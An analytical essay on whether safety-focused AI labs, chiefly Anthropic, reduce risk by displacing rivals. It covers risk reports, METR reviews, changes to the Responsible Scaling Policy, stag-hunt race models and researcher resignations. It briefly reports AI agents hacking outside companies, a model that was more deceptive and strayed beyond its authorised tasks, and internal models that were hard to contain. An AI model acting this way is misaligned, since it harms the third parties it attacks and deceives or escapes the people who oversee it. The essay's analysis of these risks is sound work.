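Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models, meaning a tendency to pursue goals that nobody intended, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic claims that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that its safeguards would probably contain the harm from narrower kinds.

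*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, says that Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It also says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Anyone comparing labs by their stated protections during those months would have given Anthropic too much credit.

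In October, METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. The reviewers thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

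Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing.

The review provides fairly reassuring evidence about the risk in July but very little about the safety gap between Anthropic and its rivals. If Anthropic's models were safe mostly because they couldn't do enough harm, a rival's equally capable models would have been about as safe, and replacing them with Anthropic's would have prevented almost no harm. The gap should matter more as models become able to cause a catastrophe. But METR's main reason for agreeing will no longer apply then, and the safety of Anthropic's models will depend on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing.

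That time may be close. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Rivals have become more careful too

The safety gap also depends on the rival. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which surprised OpenAI's staff. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said on August 18 that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it delayed a model that same week, citing a safety review. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training based on trial and error, after a series of misalignment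 incidents.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported on September 28. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the public waited perhaps a month or two longer for a new model.

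This evidence is mixed. OpenAI's training produced a worse-behaved model, which is a sign of danger, but its tests caught the problem and the company cancelled a planned launch. A lab that launched anyway, or never ran the tests, would be much more dangerous to leave in the lead. Anthropic has had incidents too, including some in which Claude hacked outsiders. Counting known incidents is a poor way to rank the labs, because a lab that looks harder for them and reports more will appear to have more.

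A small safety improvement by a rival makes the world safer, but it can remove most of the benefit of displacing that rival, which makes the case for expanding the careful lab much weaker. The earlier guess was 75 units of harm per dollar for the careful lab and 100 for an average rival. If each dollar the careful lab spends displaces 90 cents of rival spending, it adds 75 units of harm and prevents 90, a net reduction of 15. If the rival becomes 15 percent safer, the same dollar prevents only 76.5 units, and the net reduction falls by nine tenths, to 1.5.

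### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), when a model reached a certain level of capability. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. This was the clearest published reason to expect Anthropic to stop where a less careful lab would continue.

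The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

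Anthropic also narrowed some requirements as it came closer to having to meet them. In May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic said the few employees capable of such a theft didn't significantly affect the risks in question. That may be correct, but an outsider would expect to see this kind of change whether Anthropic had learned something or just found the standard inconvenient.

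Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic justifies the change in the introduction by arguing that the danger to society depends on all developers. If one paused to improve safety while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

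Anthropic (2026), announcing the change, gave three further reasons. First, the company had found it harder than expected to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, since the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

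The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if others didn't match them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

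Version 3.0 also dropped the threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, once a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed it but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult (Anthropic (2026) is a dated record of such updates). Two weeks later, the only remaining threshold was a much higher one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. However, Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for certainty about the lower threshold.

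### The commitments about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay, which depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
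| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when displacement is supposed to be most valuable. The first applies only while Anthropic is clearly ahead, and Bostrom thinks any current lead is a matter of months. The second applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, and it guarantees only that Anthropic will be at least as safe as they are, so Anthropic could meet it without being any safer.

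Later versions changed less. Version 3.1, in April, stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, and the policy now says that it "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.4, in July, revised the research threshold again. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but growing obstacles kept overall progress steady, because that trend might well continue instead of accelerating. Version 3.4 also stopped guaranteeing that all regular-clearance staff would see a completely unredacted risk report, guaranteeing it instead to at least 200 employees, and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version.

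These definitions became important in November. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on November 9 Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the research threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner sees no contradiction, because the first statement is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going. If Anthropic expects a highly capable model soon, its obligation to delay may depend mostly on how far ahead it thinks it is.

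### Has the argument become an excuse?

The displacement argument assumes that Anthropic will be more careful than its rivals. Since February, however, Anthropic has used the danger of falling behind those rivals as a reason not to commit to some precautions. Critics can fairly object that the same reasoning could justify dropping almost any expensive precaution. Anthropic would then stay at the frontier but gradually lose the extra care that justifies its being there.

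*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises nine complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. They include the new RSP, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei, the chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility of the new policy. He called the spending ordinary business, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the comment about second place.

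Amodei also listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety: supporting a Californian law on frontier AI, filtering biological information very aggressively, delaying its Mythos model, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices also differ in how much they affect the safety gap between Anthropic and its rivals. Filtering makes a model less dangerous than a rival's equivalent, while supporting a law affects every lab and would be valuable even if Anthropic's models were no safer than anyone else's.

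The claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe is the displacement claim in reverse. If Anthropic pauses alone, its own harm stops, but its rivals take over some of its work. If Anthropic does three quarters as much harm per dollar as its rivals, total harm rises only if they take over more than three quarters of that work. The evidence on customers and investment gives little reason to expect this over several years. Anthropic can reply that it would also lose research and influence, but then the argument against pausing depends on how much good those do.

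Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny. A real pause would also have been a believable warning to everyone else. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to think it better to be honest about that than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards.

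They also see real gains. Anthropic's new risk reports cover models it uses internally and explain why it decided to proceed, which no other frontier company did in a structured way. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because its rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it has to publish a comparison with those rivals and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals. In October it announced that it had met one of them early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

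Most of these gains make it easier to judge how safe Anthropic is, and a few make its models safer. Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely grades its own progress, as Williams and Freund complain. The displacement argument depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the developers it displaces. The new policy guarantees a smaller gap than the old one appeared to promise, and the actual gap depends on what Anthropic chooses to do.

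### What it costs to stay at the frontier

Competition can make a lab less careful even if no one there cares less about safety. Suppose a careful lab spends two months longer than its rivals on precautions for each model and is otherwise equally fast. If the precautions only delay releases while research continues, its products stay two months behind. If the lab also has to finish the precautions before training its next model, it falls another two months behind with each model and is eight months behind after four. It then has to cut the precautions or leave the frontier.

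Careful labs that fall behind drop out of the comparison, which creates a selection effect. Those still at the frontier tend to be labs whose extra precautions did little to hold them back, labs that relaxed their precautions, and labs with some other advantage that made up for them. The fact that a careful lab is still at the frontier is therefore little evidence that its caution holds it back much.

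Precautions that take little money or time can still prevent a lot of harm. Anthropic says that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't weaken them. A lab with better researchers or more loyal customers can also give up some speed and stay competitive. The argument that competition erodes precautions is more worrying for those that will matter most later, such as holding back a model for months to study whether it is misaligned. Anthropic itself says that safeguards for more capable models may be too costly for one company to put in place alone.

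### When rivals copy good practices

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks competition can also improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and they have to match its responsible practices to compete for the same staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

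The best-documented case is Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies later built filters like its own against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The timing suggests Anthropic had some influence, but its rivals also faced pressure from governments and the public, and might have written something similar anyway.

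Rivals can also copy a lab's decision to loosen its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding anything like its risk reports.

If the Race to the Top works, it could easily matter more than displacement. In the earlier example, a careful lab's entry raised total harm from 10,000 units to 10,500, because it displaced only half as much spending as it added. If the newcomer's example makes its rivals 10 percent safer, total harm falls to 9,600. An improvement of just under 6 percent would be enough to bring it back to 10,000.

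When the careful lab's example leads rivals to improve, the safety gap shrinks. Before the rivals improved, each additional billion dollars the careful lab spent added a net 25 units of harm. Afterwards it adds 30, because the rival spending it displaces is less harmful than before. A lab can therefore be good for the world because of its example and still make things worse by growing, unless growth makes its example more influential.

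Amodei says the Race to the Top works better for a leading company, though it still works to some extent for one that isn't leading, and he acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field". So his disagreement with people who want Anthropic to stay slightly behind is partly about how much influence it would lose. Anthropic published its first RSP six months before Claude 3 matched or beat the best public models, which is some evidence that a lab can be influential without leading.

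### Doubts inside both companies

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

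OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The Axios report doesn't let us compare the two companies' models, but it is evidence against a large safety gap. If Anthropic's methods were much better than OpenAI's, we might expect its staff to be noticeably more confident, unless its models were also more capable or its staff were harder to satisfy.

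Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a binding promise to do so. The pause's effect on the safety gap depends on what OpenAI does with models of similar strength and how Anthropic uses its own in the meantime. A lab that stops releasing models but uses them to speed up its research loses some customers to rivals and may still bring dangerous AI closer.

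## When every lab says someone else would build it

Any lab can argue that it should build dangerous AI because someone worse would otherwise build it. Founders of several frontier labs have said something like this, and each could name a rival they trusted less. Others later made the same argument about most of the labs they founded.

### Eleven years of less trusted rivals

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. OpenAI launched that December. The emails became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

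The rival Altman and Musk had in mind was DeepMind, the first lab in this chain, which Google had bought in 2014. They didn't want it to win, even though its founders also worried about AI. One founder, Shane Legg, had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

OpenAI's founders soon distrusted each other too. In September 2017, while they were negotiating who would control a for-profit version of OpenAI, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman. He agreed with Musk that DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", but pointed out that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk create one.

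Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Amodei has since said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In his November 2026 essay, he says the "Race to the Top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so his argument still includes a rival who can't be trusted.

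In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That July he launched his own lab, xAI, and said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic. Sutskever helped fire Altman from OpenAI in November 2023, and seven months later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

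All of these founders may have been right about their rivals. But if five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. The belief is therefore weak evidence that a particular lab is careful, and outsiders need another reason to accept it, such as a record of precautions that required sacrifices.

There is also a selection effect, because the founders we observe are the ones who judged their own entry most favourably. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose founding another lab would do harm, and ten teams could found one. If each team has an 80 percent chance of judging this correctly, and their mistakes are independent, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one team goes ahead.

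Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all still build advanced models, so the new labs have added to the competition rather than replaced the older ones. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which additional teams often increase the danger. New labs also train the people who start the next ones. If every new lab has a 50 percent chance of leading to another, founding one adds two labs on average, including the first. Someone deciding whether to found OpenAI in 2015 should have counted some of the racing that Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence later added, along with any good they did.

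Zarkesh (2026), a former Anthropic employee, thinks the argument also affects how a lab sees its competitors. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh writes that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. That gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, because its own acceleration becomes harder to defend if OpenAI turns out to be fairly responsible. Zarkesh found that becoming less cynical about other people meant becoming less comfortable with one's own work. This is a reason to give less weight to what any lab says about its rivals, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about OpenAI.

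### Two countries and a stag hunt

The argument assumes that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Carlsmith shows how much depends on this with a two-country example. If your country builds superintelligence and the other doesn't, there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction, and if humanity survives, your country shapes the new world order. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60 percent, and if humanity survives, that country shapes the order. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent and the order is somewhere in between.

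If the other country is certain to rush, you have a strong case for rushing too, because you would be safer and you would prefer the result. But if it will hold back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent. You would accept that only if you cared a great deal about who shapes the future.

Some invented values make the choice easier to see. Say that a world shaped by your country is worth 100 to you, one shaped by the other country is worth 50, a shared one is worth 75, and extinction is worth nothing. If both race, each is equally likely to win and only the winner's system matters. Your expected values are then:

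| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| You race | 50 | 35 |

This is a stag hunt. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare otherwise. In the table, each country likewise does better by matching the other's choice. They can settle into both holding back or both racing, and in either case neither wants to change course alone.

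A prisoner's dilemma is harsher. Two suspects would do better if both stayed silent than if both talked, but each does better by talking, whatever the other does. The race would become a prisoner's dilemma if you valued the shared world at less than about 56, because racing alone would then be worth more than mutual restraint. Carlsmith thinks AI development might not be the prisoner's dilemma people often assume it is, because a catastrophe would be so bad that each side may want to hold back if the other does.

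In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. With the values in the table, holding back is the better choice if the other country is more than 46 percent likely to hold back too. Carlsmith warns that expectations can be self-fulfilling. If each side announces that the other will obviously race, both will probably race.

Labs differ from countries in ways that should make restraint easier. American labs share a government that can bind them, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation. A lab that says it is motivated by safety also shouldn't care nearly as much about who wins as a country does. If it cares only about survival, it should hold back if there is more than an 11 percent chance that its one rival will do the same. But a lab has several rivals. If there are four, any one of which could spoil the restraint, and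 they decide independently, each has to be at least 58 percent likely to hold back.

The analysis so far assumes that only the first system matters. Carlsmith notes that if your rushing adds to the danger from the other side's rushing, restraint may be the only rational choice for both. He doesn't put a number on this, but we can calculate one from his figures. If both sides build superintelligence, humanity survives only if both systems are safe. Assuming their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, so the risk of extinction is 80 percent. If the more careful side had stayed out, the risk would have been 60 percent. By joining, the careful side raises the risk, even though its system is safer and its rival would have raced anyway.

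Independence is an extreme assumption. If both labs use similar methods, their systems may fail for the same reasons. If the careful lab's system fails only in cases where the rival's would have failed anyway, the risk stays at 60 percent. The careful lab lowers the risk only if it can prevent the rival's system from being built or from doing damage. Suppose the risk is 50 percent if the careful lab finishes first and stops the rival, and 80 percent otherwise. Joining then reduces the risk only if the careful lab has more than a two-thirds chance of finishing first and stopping the rival.

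### Treating the race as fixed

Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, challenged the assumption that nobody can slow the race in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She thought people who worried about AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down without looking into it. She argued that people have held back many valuable technologies, including human cloning, geoengineering, nuclear power and some kinds of medical research. Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off with more weapons whatever the other side does. But if advanced AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, winning is worth little, and a competitor who learns this has a selfish reason to slow down.

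Her examples show that people don't build everything they could profit from, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that could give one country a decisive military advantage. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first. Bengio uses the story to argue for trying harder this time, but it also shows that two sides can both understand the danger and still race.

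Some people think you should act on the policy you would want everyone in your position to follow. Since everyone would be better off if nobody raced, this seems to imply that Anthropic should stop racing. Carlsmith replies, in a footnote to his 2025 post about joining Anthropic, that some current and potential competitors appear to have beliefs and values that would lead them to race regardless. Their choices aren't correlated with Anthropic's, so they wouldn't stop if Anthropic did.

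This is a good answer to the claim that one lab's restraint amounts to everyone's restraint, but it doesn't show that racing helps. Suppose a lab cares only about survival and its rival is certain to race. Racing raises the chance of survival from 40 to 45 percent if only the first system matters, but lowers it a lot if both systems get built and fail independently. The answer also has to be true of the particular rivals that matter. A lab can't observe what a competitor would do if everyone else held back, and a company that is racing has reasons to sound determined.

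### Racing while asking for limits

Another reply is that a lab can race for as long as others do and still support binding limits on everyone, just as a person can drive to work and vote for a tax on driving. Carlsmith comes close to making such support a condition of racing. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of developing it, and he thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might develop it instead. He therefore says that Anthropic should be ready to support efforts to stop anyone from building it until people understand much better how to do so safely.

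The reply is convincing only if the lab supports limits, and the labs' record on this is uneven. In his first email to Musk about the project, Altman wrote that they would obviously comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It argued that the federal government should handle such matters. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the state's power to act against developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

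In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down deliberately. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text, which describes every company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

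That September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve AI more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. That step makes promises easier to check, but slowing AI development depends mainly on the other two, which need others to agree.

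He also said he hadn't supported slowing down in 2023 because models were then so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is that extra time is worth more now than it was then, which is a respectable reason for changing his mind. It also means that Anthropic spent its first five years racing without supporting a general slowdown.

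The details of a law matter more than general support for one. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked. According to Mowshowitz, it would have overridden so much state law that passing it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. In his November essay, Amodei instead says that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He now wants legislation to include a speed limit that prevents AI from fully taking over its own development. Mowshowitz supports much of this but objects to the overall strategy. He argues that if a lab races to superintelligence while setting a good example, others will copy the racing as well as the example, and he considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice woefully inadequate.

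OpenAI has also started to ask for limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed using perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. OpenAI then published its own models' perplexity scores. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because labs guard such information closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. But OpenAI may expect to benefit commercially from a limit based on perplexity. The measure is also only a rough guide to danger, since later training and safety filters affect what a model does too.

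On November 30 Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes him as adding that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's actions are just as mixed. Ten days after saying in August that it would slow development, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

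Statements like these are easy to make, so voluntary delays are better evidence. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Zarkesh adds that Anthropic has moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and gives it a great deal of credit for these decisions. They are real sacrifices in a close race, and in a stag hunt they also give rivals a reason to expect more restraint. But the delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei thinks would be valuable, and Anthropic can reverse these decisions, just as it dropped its promise to pause.

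Labs face some obstacles that none of them can remove alone. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out that companies that agreed to joint restraint would currently risk antitrust prosecution or lawsuits. Amodei likewise says some kinds of coordination need government support. This makes it more reasonable for labs to ask for a law instead of stopping together, though they could still lobby for it much harder.

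In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says he thinks Anthropic hasn't done nearly enough. He isn't sure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than the competition, but he is confident that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. A leader who needs the public to support unprecedented limits should be able to answer that question directly.

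The second reply fits the labs' behaviour much better in late 2026 than it did two years earlier. The decisive test would be whether a lab accepted a binding limit that made it lose its lead. Zarkesh doubts that Anthropic would find this easy, because the company believes its lead is good for the world and there will be reasonable objections to any particular limit.

### Whether to stay

Individual employees face a similar problem. A researcher who resigns may only make room for someone who cares less, and one person's work probably changes very little.

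The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each person's share of a harm even if the share is too small to notice. If a hundred researchers each bring dangerous AI three days closer, together they bring it about ten months closer, which is why Conjecture warned about many researchers reasoning this way.

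The beans example doesn't cover someone whose replacement would do exactly the same work. Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support, and he opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Judged only by its consequences, taking the job seems obviously right. Williams objected that judging it this way treats George as a mere channel for producing good results and ignores his special responsibility for what he himself does. In Williams's view, George's deepest commitments can't be just one more item to weigh against what other people would do.

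George has a stronger case for taking the job than a founder has for starting a new lab. There is one vacancy, so by taking it he keeps the zealous chemist out. Someone who founds a lab creates new positions and leaves the old ones open. One could therefore think that George should take the job but that Anthropic's founders should not have started the company.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reproduces his statement. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He thought that trying to solve alignment at top speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better course existed. He was hopeful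 about coordination, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more likely. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, notes that Coxon left two months before he would have received his shares, so he gave up a lot of money.

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon about the danger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.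 These answers confirm that people inside the lab use the argument, but they don't defend it, and someone could accept both answers and still conclude that Coxon was right to leave.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, and was about to join the evaluator METR. He described former colleagues who felt trapped because they thought less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He didn't think the problem was specific to Anthropic, and thought it was partly luck that the company hadn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. He chose to work on making the labs visible to outsiders because he doubted that the public would demand restraint while it couldn't see what was happening.

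In October, Bengio appealed to researchers he had trained and others who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had once ignored warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. He said he wasn't judging those who stayed at AI companies, and granted that they had real reasons, especially access to information and resources the public lacks. But he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, and that people who truly put safety first should leave.

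He also rejected both common forms of the "someone else" argument: that the United States must build such AI before China does, and that each American company must build it before the others because only it will behave morally. He rejected them because neither country, and none of the companies, is prepared to build it safely. This is a strong argument for stopping everyone, but it is less effective against a lab that claims only to be less dangerous than its rivals, since a 50 percent risk is lower than a 60 percent risk even if both are unacceptable.

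The effect of following Bengio's advice would depend on who left. Labs might slow down if they lost the scarce skills of people who make models more capable, but if only safety researchers resigned, the labs might move just as fast with less care. Bengio replies that the safety researchers would be useful elsewhere, for instance at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero is another organisation founded by someone who doesn't trust the existing ones to build AI. It has no shareholders, and Bengio says it is running a different race, but its funders should still ask whether its discoveries could speed up the labs it was meant to improve on.

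Carlsmith gives the fullest case for working at a frontier lab. He thinks a job can do good even at an organisation that does harm overall, so he doesn't need to be sure that Anthropic does good overall to work there. He says employees should expect by default to strengthen whatever the organisation is doing, but that some safety work has a large enough effect in another direction to outweigh this. He is wary of stories in which Anthropic does good by taking steps that would cripple it commercially. He also thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race, even if other labs don't, and turn to advocacy or published safety research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. In the first comment on his post, Michael Dickens asked what conditions would make that the right decision.
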